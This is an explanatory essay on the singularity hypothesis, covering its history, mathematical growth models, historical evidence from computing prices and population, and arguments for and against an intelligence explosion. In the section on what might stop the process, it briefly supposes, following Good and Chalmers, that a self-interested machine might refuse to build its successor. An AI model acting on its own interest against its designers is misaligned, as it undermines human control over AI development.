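# The singularity hypothesis: the case for and against runaway technological acceleration, and the comparison with travel near the speed of light

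## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that some quantity, such as technological power or machine intelligence, will grow at an accelerating rate and so cause a discontinuity in human history, meaning a break after which the past is no guide to the future. Philosophers, computer scientists, economists and science-fiction writers have argued about the idea for decades, usually calling it "the singularity". In the best-known version, which concerns artificial intelligence (AI), machines become good enough at designing machines to build better successors, the successors do the same, and machines soon become far more capable than people.

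In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays by advocates and critics, Eden, Moor and colleagues found that accounts of the singularity differed on its causes, its timescale and whether it was an event or a period. All the accounts included acceleration and discontinuity, so the editors defined the singularity by those two features. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad spells out the definition in three parts: a singularity hypothesis specifies a quantity, predicts that its growth will accelerate, and predicts that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

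Each part can be defined in more than one way. For the quantity, writers have chosen the number of computations a dollar buys each second, the total output of the economy, or the energy that flows through each gram of a system. Some of these are easy to measure, but the AI version uses intelligence, which is not. Thorstad grants only for the sake of argument that a machine's general intelligence can be expressed as a number.

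Advocates tend to have a large discontinuity in mind. Thorstad cites Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum at a machine 100 to 1,000 times more intelligent than a human. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden (2016) later added superintelligence to the definition as a third common feature, saying that the earlier version had taken it as implied. He also noted that some authors expect the superintelligent beings to be enhanced humans rather than machines.

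One can accept only some of these claims. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the acceleration and even the superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier jumps in complexity.

### Where the word comes from

Writers described runaway acceleration in history well before anyone called it a singularity. In 1904 the American writer Henry Adams proposed a formula for technological acceleration, measured by coal consumption, and in 1909 he drew history as a curve that approaches a vertical line. According to Eden and colleagues, his formulas put the climax at about 2025.

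This use of the word "singularity" goes back to *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". He gave the idea only one sentence, with no mechanism or date, and did not say which of the two men chose the word.

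The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, then applied the word to the mechanism. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the passage that Singularity Weblog reprints, he compared the arrival of minds greater than ours to the centre of a black hole. He also complained that writers could no longer set a story more than a century ahead without a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

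A decade later, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) described four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a range that ends four years from now. In Vinge's view, von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches".

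The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He extrapolated long-running trends in computing to predict a singularity around 2045, and called it a "rupture in the fabric of human history".

### Three ideas with one name

By the 2000s, people were using the word "singularity" for three different ideas: runaway progress, an unpredictable future and self-improving machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing in 2007 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, distinguished the three and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

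He called the idea he linked with Kurzweil *accelerating change*. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and therefore speeds up, so people who expect the next few decades to resemble the last few will underestimate the change ahead. The strong form adds that change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict roughly when a given technology will arrive.

Vinge's idea is the *event horizon*, named for the boundary around a black hole from behind which no light escapes. The core claim is that minds better than ours would make the future different in kind, and not merely richer in gadgets. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, Yudkowsky explained, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. (The example proves less than it seems to. A spectator who cannot guess a single one of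 Deep Blue's moves can still predict, quite safely, that it will beat an amateur.)

Good's idea is the *intelligence explosion*. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. When AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, the loop is called recursive self-improvement. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, so the process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction until it reaches physical limits.

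Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend today's trend in computer chips smoothly to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people. The strong event-horizon claim implies that nobody can make that forecast, while the strong explosion claim implies that the forecast greatly underestimates the speed of progress.

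The three claims also require different evidence. Accelerating change and the intelligence explosion are both claims about growth, which can be tested if "accelerating" is defined carefully. A century of smooth progress in computing would support accelerating change, but it would be of little help in judging whether an AI can redesign itself. The event horizon is a claim about what people can foresee, so no growth curve could confirm or refute it.

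### Four kinds of growth

A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 gains more at every step, so it accelerates in absolute terms, but its percentage growth rate stays at 100 percent per step. Thorstad notes that growth rates usually mean percentage rates, and on that reading exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, does not accelerate.

The table compares four curves that all start at 1. The linear curve is 1 + *t*, where *t* is in years, and the exponential curve is 2^*t*. The S-curve, or logistic curve, is 100/(1 + 99 × 2^−*t*). It starts out exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling, here 100. The hyperbolic curve is 10/(10 − *t*), which is the textbook curve 1/(1 − *t*) with time counted in decades.

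| Year | Linear | Exponential | S-curve | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.88 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7.48 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 24.4 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 83.8 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 10.9 | 955 | 90.6 | 100 |
| 9.999 | 11.0 | 1,023 | 91.2 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 91.2 | no finite value |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 99.99 | none |

The exponential passes a million by year 20, but its value and slope are still finite then and at every later date, so the curve never turns vertical. It has no special moment either, since any stretch looks like any other if the graph is redrawn with a taller axis. Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year. It takes 20 years if the quantity doubles every two years.

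For most of the decade, the hyperbolic column looks the weakest of the four. Its first doubling takes five years, the next takes two and a half, the one after that a year and a quarter, and so on, each half as long as the last. These infinitely many intervals add up to exactly ten years, so the curve rises without limit as it approaches year 10.

Singular growth is growth that would become infinite at a finite date. It is the extreme case of super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising until the curve overtakes every exponential.

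The two curves differ in how strongly the quantity feeds back on itself. Growth is exponential if its speed is proportional to the quantity's size, and hyperbolic if its speed is proportional to the square of that size. Any fixed power above 1, even 1.01, also leads to infinity at a finite date, though a later one, so small differences in the assumed feedback matter a lot in this debate. Sandberg (2009) reviewed the existing models in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and found that even small increasing returns (where a given increase in inputs yields a more than proportional increase in output) tended to produce radical growth.

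Proponents differ on how much of this the hypothesis needs. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh, a sceptic, complains that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one. Many proponents, he points out, argue only for exponential growth, and an exponential curve such as 2^*t* has no singularity, unlike 1/(1 − *t*), which has one at *t* = 1. Others go further, as in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, described by Thorstad, in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

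*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. Vinge's version is the weak one. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) required only that exponential growth in hardware continue long enough to create our successors. The argument that nothing physical can become infinite is surely correct, but it refutes only the strong singularity, not Vinge's.

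The table shows why sceptics favour the S-curve. In its first three years it reaches 1.98, 3.88 and 7.48, compared with 2, 4 and 8 for the exponential. Ordinary measurement error could easily hide a gap of under 7 percent, so anyone with only the early data would have had no good way to tell which curve they were on. By year 10, the exponential is eleven times higher.

Thorstad's example of a failed extrapolation is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a well-known 1960 model, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues assumed that hyperbolic growth would continue, which implied an infinite population by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations instead projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

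Even if all growth eventually levels off in an S-curve, the singularity hypothesis could still be true, because we still wouldn't know how high the ceiling is. If machine intelligence levelled off at a million times the human level, the discontinuity would happen anyway.

Intelligence also has no obvious unit, unlike money or transistor counts, so a claim that it is growing exponentially means little until somebody says how they are measuring it. Walsh notes that whether the growth is exponential depends entirely on the scale. If intelligence is measured by its logarithm, exponential growth becomes linear. (Hyperbolic growth still goes to infinity at the same date on a logarithmic scale.)

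### The debate in late 2026

Klainerman describes two events of September 8, 2026, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and the AI researcher Jacob Coxon publicly accused his former employers of racing towards self-improving superintelligence at the risk of human extinction. Klainerman, a mathematician, thinks no present system comes close to improving itself without human help, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started".

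Advocates of the hypothesis mainly argue that technology has long been accelerating and that machines able to design better machines would speed it up further. Economists and philosophers, including Thorstad, object that each advance is harder to make than the last. Other critics argue that different technologies follow different growth curves, so a trend in computer chips is a poor guide to progress in batteries or medicine. Still others argue that physical law may limit technology as firmly as it keeps a spacecraft from reaching the speed of light.

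## The case from the long record of acceleration

The historical argument for the singularity hypothesis starts from the shrinking time between major technological advances. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimates that people took tens of thousands of years to get from sharp edges to fire and the wheel. By the year 1000, a major shift in technology took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. If the cause of this acceleration persists, a few more reductions in that time might be enough to bring a break with the past.

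A trend alone is weak evidence, because trends can stop. The historical case is stronger where someone has proposed a cause for the trend and compared it with data. The two best examples concern the price of computing and the size of the human population.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil proposes that feedback causes the acceleration. People use the tools from one round of invention to make the next, as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. His model of computing assumes that the computing power a fixed sum buys is proportional to what engineers know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together, these assumptions imply exponential growth.

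Kurzweil then adds a second loop. As computing gets more cost-effective, people spend more on it, and the spending grows exponentially too. Knowledge now grows at a speed proportional to computing power times spending, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising. He calls this "double" exponential growth. Starting with 2 and squaring at every step gives the same kind of growth, with 2 becoming 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. In 2001 he thought the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, which would give the twenty-first century about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

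Doubly exponential growth is super-exponential, but it never becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that a quantity *A* growing at a speed proportional to *A* log *A* overtakes every exponential but takes forever to reach infinity. If the speed is instead proportional to a fixed power of *A* above 1, *A* reaches infinity in a finite time. Kurzweil, who did most to popularize the singularity, does not predict this second kind of growth. He writes that growth rates in his scenario remain finite and that the rupture is only apparent, and he has found it hard to explain how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge.

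No single technology improves for ever. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil describes a cascade of S-curves, in which a new technology takes over as each one levels off. The overall curve they trace out, called the envelope, keeps rising. He counts five technologies in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth.

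His evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers across the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The points curve upwards on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth would give a straight line. The doubling time was three years from 1910 to 1950, two years from 1950 to 1966, and about one year by the end of the century. He chose famous machines rather than a random sample, but the curve he fitted to them rises by fourteen powers of ten, and a different choice of machines would not eliminate so large a rise.

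Kurzweil's series stops around 2000, and some of the predictions he based on it can now be checked. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, by about 2023. The RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia launched in late 2022 for $1,599, has a rated speed of about 83 trillion standard-precision operations per second. That is about 5 × 10^13 per $1,000, or roughly 1/400 of the forecast. Inflation and the faster low-precision arithmetic that neural networks can use explain only part of the gap.

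Between the end of his curve and that card, the doubling time was roughly a year and a half, an estimate based on only two points. Computing therefore kept growing exponentially for two more decades, partly through the kind of handover he described, this time from processors that do a few things at once to graphics chips that do thousands. But the doubling time did not keep shrinking, which it would have to do for growth to be double exponential.

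### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) found acceleration over a much longer period. He starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The percentage growth rate of technology is then proportional to population.

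Kremer's other assumption, which comes from Thomas Malthus, is that for most of history population rose to whatever level the available technology could support. Together, the two assumptions create a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas, which then support a larger population. The population's *percentage* growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, which makes its growth hyperbolic.

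He tested the prediction on estimates of world population going back to one million BC, when there were perhaps 125,000 members of *Homo erectus*. In his simplest regression, annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. The last column of the table applies that ratio to his population figures.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth until the next estimate (% a year) | Growth on Kremer's line (% a year) |
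|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1300 (Black Death) | 360 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.58 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 2.33 |

Population size accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth across the 37 intervals, or 62 percent when Kremer gave long intervals more weight. He got almost the same slope using only the figures after 200 BC, so the result did not depend on speculative estimates of prehistoric populations.

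A correlation between two rising quantities could be a coincidence, so Kremer looked for places where the loop had run independently. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas from melting ice sheets separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If population drives invention, the larger regions, which started with more people, should have advanced further.

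By 1500, the technology of the regions separated by the sea ranked in order of their size. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australia had hunter-gatherers, and Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that chance alone would put the four surviving regions in order of size only one time in 24. This suggests that population mattered, but the regions also differed in climate, soil and wildlife, and four or five cases are too few to separate those causes from population.

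The early population figures are rough, but Kremer argues that random errors would weaken the pattern rather than create it, and he found the same pattern in three other sets of estimates. Long-run charts of world economic output add less support than they appear to, because they share data with his work. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023) reports that Angus Maddison's widely used series draws heavily on the same population atlas as Kremer for the years before 1500, and that Bradford De Long's series uses Kremer's own population figures.

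After the 1960s the relationship broke down. Population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year and then fell while population kept rising. The 1960 model of von Foerster and colleagues, which relied on the same relationship, gave Friday, 13 November 2026 as the day population would become infinite, though Kremer presumes they were joking. When that day passed last month, more than 8 billion people were alive and their number was growing by less than 1 percent a year. Kremer's line would put growth at more than 4 percent.

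Kremer had already offered an explanation in 1993. When technology improves faster than population can grow, people get richer, and beyond a certain income they have fewer children. Better technology then no longer produces more people, so half of the feedback loop between population and technology is gone. The acceleration did not continue in living standards either. Kremer notes that growth in income per head rose from 0.5 to 2 percent a year over the nineteenth century and certainly did not rise by as much again in the twentieth.

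### Do milestones only look crowded?

Advocates also point to lists of major events, from the origin of life to the Internet, whose dates get closer together towards the present. An early chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book plots such events using data from the physicist Theodore Modis, one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains that he pooled 302 dates from fifteen lists and grouped them into 28 milestones. One list came without dates, so Modis added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses.

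He then fitted two curves to the amount of change per milestone. On the exponential fit, each gap between milestones is less than half as long as the last, so infinitely many milestones fit before a fixed date. This fit predicted the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with a new one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that. The S-curve fit predicted the next two in 2033 and 2078. The exponential forecast was clearly wrong, but given the data behind it, we can learn little about technology from its failure.

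In an afterthought, Modis wonders whether there has been any acceleration at all. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list of milestones, and he doubted that people a thousand years from now would know what it was. He suggests that the whole pattern could arise just because we remember recent events better than distant ones. This objection to milestone lists is hard to answer. It does not affect Kurzweil's prices or Kremer's population figures, which do not depend on what people find memorable, so the historical case is stronger without the lists.

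The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks that the acceleration is missing from ordinary life as well. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, compares what he has seen since his birth in 1956 with what his grandmother saw between the 1880s and the 1960s. She witnessed the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, most vaccines, nuclear power and the computer, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent. He saw the information age, the contraceptive pill and a Moon landing that led to little. (He also accuses singularity enthusiasts of carrying Moore's law over to fields where it does not belong.)

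One reader who replied to Nordmann's article had at first agreed with him, but changed his mind while listing the inventions that had reached ordinary people since about 1957, including microprocessors, satellite navigation, MRI scanners, email and container shipping. Another pointed out that the comparison depends on which inventions one picks. Child mortality is a better measure than a list of inventions, but it cannot fall below zero, so after a fall of 80 percent no later generation can gain as much, however good its medicine. Still, Nordmann is right that chips can keep improving exponentially for decades without daily life changing any faster.

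### Innovation per person

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, the physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005) took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by world population. His fitted curve peaks in 1873 and falls throughout the twentieth century. US patents per head of the US population peak in 1916. He concluded that technology had reached 85 percent of its economic limit and would reach 90 percent in 2018. If such lists favour recent events, the decline is more striking because it appears despite that bias.

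Both results come from dividing by population. Huebner himself says that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but that population grew faster. Kurzweil's chart *U.S. Patents Granted* uses the same patent-office table without dividing by population. Modis (2005) replied in *Discussion of Huebner Article* that innovators are a shrinking share of humanity. If so, the average per person can fall even while each innovator does as well as ever.

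The singularity hypothesis depends more on the total number of inventions than on the number per person, since everyone can use an invention regardless of how many people it took to produce it. But the decline in inventions per person is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Kremer's model, which assumes that inventiveness per person stays constant.

The patent rate has also risen again. According to the magazine Reason (2005), Huebner's patent rate halved by 1985 and then recovered to 75 percent of its peak by 1999. The table *U.S. Granted Patents* from the economic database FRED lists 167,115 patents of US origin for 2019. That is about 500 per million people, more than in any decade on Huebner's chart. The fall and the rise may not reflect changes in how inventive Americans are, because patent counts also depend on what the law allows people to patent and how keen companies are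 to file.

### S-curves made of S-curves

Modis mainly objects to treating growth as exponential at all. He argues that natural growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that is left, so it follows an S-curve, which looks exponential only early on. He calculates that once growth has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 percent too high, which is a clear difference. He also assumes that something must reach about a tenth of its final size before it can have a serious impact on society. So if a trend is already important and still looks exponential, its ceiling should be only about seven to fourteen times its current level, which would be far too low for a singularity.

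The assumption about impact holds for his example of tree seedlings, which a rabbit can eat, but computing is a counterexample. Personal computers had transformed office work by the early 1990s, using chips with around a million transistors. By 2012 the largest chips had several billion.

Modis also answers Kurzweil's handovers by arguing that a series of small S-curves can trace out a large S-curve, which levels off too. His two examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements in four waves and the building of Italy's railways in three. Both used up a limited stock, since there are only so many stable elements and only so many places in Italy worth connecting. The two men disagree about whether technology as a whole has such a stock and how large it is. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy set an eventual limit but does not expect technology to get near it this century.

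Modis's own forecasts were too low, whereas Kurzweil's were too high. In 2012 Modis expected the number of transistors per chip to grow at most eightfold. Nvidia's H100 graphics chip, launched in 2022, has 80 billion, about 25 times as many as the Intel processor that was his latest data point. He also said the Internet boom was over for the time being and predicted a decade of slow growth, but the number of users roughly doubled over the next ten years.

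Early data give very little indication of where an S-curve will level off. The S-curve that Modis fits to world population in the twentieth century is already flattening. The one he fits to the past two thousand years has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, give or take 75 percent.

### Is knowledge growing in a straight line?

In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024), Kang, Fu and colleagues tried to measure knowledge itself. They mapped the citations among 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million US patents from 1976 to 2020. For each year they calculated an index of how much order the citations create. The index is the difference between the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the works' citation counts alone and the entropy of the whole network's structure.

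The number of publications grew exponentially, but the index grew in a straight line. In individual fields the line had kinks where its slope changed, and these were more likely when a field had produced a highly disruptive paper. Kang and colleagues think that people have mistaken these local bursts for exponential growth in general. As a separate check, they took 61 mathematical conjectures that mathematicians had proved since 1960 and found no significant change in the time from conjecture to proof. (The sample predates AI-generated proofs.)

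The choice of entropy matters a great deal here because the entropy of *n* items cannot exceed the logarithm of *n*. When the number of papers grows exponentially, the index's maximum rises only linearly, so the index could not have kept growing exponentially whatever happened to knowledge. This illustrates Walsh's warning that exponential growth on one scale is linear growth on another. The patent result is harder to explain this way, because patents multiplied more slowly than papers and their index still rose linearly. Kang and colleagues also caution that the index is new and does not account for the papers' content.

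### From the record to the future

Ord argues that a model of runaway growth can be good even if it describes only part of a process. Until some limit takes over, it may fit better than an exponential and explain why growth is speeding up. Kremer's model did this over a 24,000-fold increase in population. Super-exponential growth has therefore happened in human affairs and lasted a very long time.

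But the same example shows why we cannot predict what comes next from the record. By 1960 the curve had held for hundreds of thousands of years, yet it failed within a generation because people began to want fewer children. A forecaster could not have predicted this from the curve, only by examining the feedback loop that produced it and asking whether each part would keep working.

The supply of additional people failed, but the acceleration could resume if something else, most obviously machines, began to supply ideas in their place. One of Nordmann's readers objected that a history of accelerating technology was only supporting evidence, and that the real question was whether anyone could build an AI that improves itself. If someone can, an intelligence explosion could follow even if Nordmann's argument about his grandmother is right.

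## The case from machines that design better machines

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is three sentences long. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything else. Quotations often end there, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, includes his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

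The passage leaves several premises unstated. People must be able to build an ultraintelligent machine. The machine must be able to improve on its own design, not only on human designs. Its successors must be able to do the same for many rounds, and they must actually do it. Each round must bring a large enough improvement, quickly enough, for the result to count as an explosion.

Good had already considered some of these premises in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, but one with the intelligence of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. A selfish machine might not want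 to design its own replacement, so Good suggested letting it improve itself instead. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, perhaps because a very large brain, like a very large company, would be too hard to organize, but he bet that it did not.

Good used "explosive" to mean only that science would develop far faster than ever before, which does not require anything to approach infinity. His dates were wrong: in 1962 he guessed 1978, and he later predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He was closer on the design, since he expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, as today's leading AI systems do.

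### From human level to superintelligence

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restated the argument with explicit premises so that critics would have to say which one they rejected. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which exceeds human intelligence by the mouse-to-human gap described earlier. He argues that people will build AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", which allows for events such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

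Chalmers offers two arguments that people will build AI. The brain appears to be a machine that follows physical laws, so a close enough simulation of it would behave like a brain. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain might not understand anything or be conscious. Chalmers replies that the argument needs only intelligent behaviour, because a machine with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

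The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but he notes that it is not extendible, because getting better at sex does not produce smarter children. Brain simulation has a similar problem, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Machine learning looks much more promising, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

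Chalmers takes the step from AI+ to AI++ from Good's argument and fills a gap in it. If people built the first AI+ and it is better than people at building such systems, it can build something better than anything people can build, and so better than itself. For this advantage to carry over from each generation to the next, Chalmers assumes a *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

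The conclusion depends heavily on this thesis. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gain instead starts at 10 percent and halves with each generation, the total gain is only about 21 percent, even after infinitely many generations. Both processes are recursive self-improvement, because in both every machine builds a better one.

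Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He expects a 10 percent gain in intelligence to lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 percent, and argues that a fairly small difference between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that one example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the pattern would last through many generations. He also objects that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many people may have been more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing computers, and Turing's computers could not design anything.

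Thorstad is right that the example proves very little, but a premise that lacks support may still be true. Chalmers needs it to hold only for one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence, which would be a few dozen if each one improves on the last by 10 percent.

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that does not rely on general intelligence. It requires one ability that improves itself, such as programming, because better programmers write programs that are better at programming. Improving that ability must also improve others, such as the ability to do science. This second requirement could fail, in which case programming ability would explode without much effect on anything else. Chalmers thinks the requirement is less demanding than it looks, because a machine that was brilliant at programming but bad at science might still be able to build one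 that was good at science.

### What might stop the process

Chalmers recognizes three structural obstacles to an intelligence explosion. Human intelligence might already be near the maximum, people might not be quite smart enough to build anything smarter than themselves, or the gains might shrink with each generation of machines. He thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of intelligence, and he considers shrinking gains the most serious obstacle.

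Chalmers, though, thinks motives are more likely to prevent an explosion. Governments might ban the research, or most people might not want an explosion. An AI+ might decline to create a successor because people designed it that way, or because it concluded that a smarter successor was against its interest, which was Good's worry about selfish machines. When Chalmers discussed a possible ban with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the government would not impose one, since a foreign power might then develop the technology first.

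These exceptions make the argument easier to defend but less useful for forecasting. Chalmers counts something as a defeater only if it stops people or machines from using an ability they already have. If anything that prevented a singularity counted, the conclusion would be almost empty. Still, someone who thought a ban or a disaster was likely could accept every step of his argument and expect no explosion.

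### Speed without greater intelligence

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines think faster and faster but no better. Either could happen without the other. The argument for a speed explosion goes back to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), in which Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, asked what would happen to the falling price of computing if computers took over the work of lowering it.

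Ord presents a simple version of the idea, which Yudkowsky had also used in 1996. Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI systems of human ability then take over the research. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, then a quarter, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so infinitely many doublings would have happened by then. This argument gives a mechanism for the hyperbolic curve described earlier.

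Chalmers combines both kinds of explosion by making each generation 10 percent more intelligent and twice as fast as the one before. The hundredfold gain in intelligence would then come less than a millionth of a second before the end of year 4, and the machines would have to design and build the 49th generation in an equally short time.

A more realistic version sets a minimum time for each doubling, because somebody still has to make and test the chips. If the minimum is half a year, the first three doublings take 3.5 years in total, as before, and every later one takes half a year. Four doublings are complete by year 4 and 16 by year 10, when computers are 65,536 times as fast as at the start. Growth is exponential from year 3.5 onwards, so there is no singularity at year 4 or any other date.

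In his own, more detailed model, Solomonoff assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every four years if the computer science community stayed at its existing size, and proportionally faster if it grew. Each year, people would spend a fixed sum on machines that joined this community. As computing got cheaper, the same money would add more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still.

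Solomonoff's model reaches infinity for any level of spending above zero. If each year's budget could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the entire human community, this takes 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5. Cutting the budget by 99 percent therefore makes the singularity take less than five times as long to arrive, because falling prices eventually drive most of the growth.

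Solomonoff also gave dates. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million, so the 10,000 machines needed to match the world's computer scientists would have cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" in about 11 more years, or around 2036. He expected a scientific community perhaps 100 times as productive, not a literal infinity, and wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He also acknowledged that his model depended on new technologies continuing to replace old ones, and that he had only faith, based on past performance, in those nobody had yet discovered.

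### Effort and resistance

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) asks how quickly a machine's intelligence would rise once it started to contribute to its own design. As Thorstad describes it, Bostrom's answer is a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that people and machines put into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The formula is true almost by definition, so the dispute is over how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

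Suppose the system does most of the design work itself, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel and growth is linear. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance instead halves whenever intelligence doubles. The rate of growth is then proportional to the square of intelligence, so growth is hyperbolic, as in the 18-month model described earlier.

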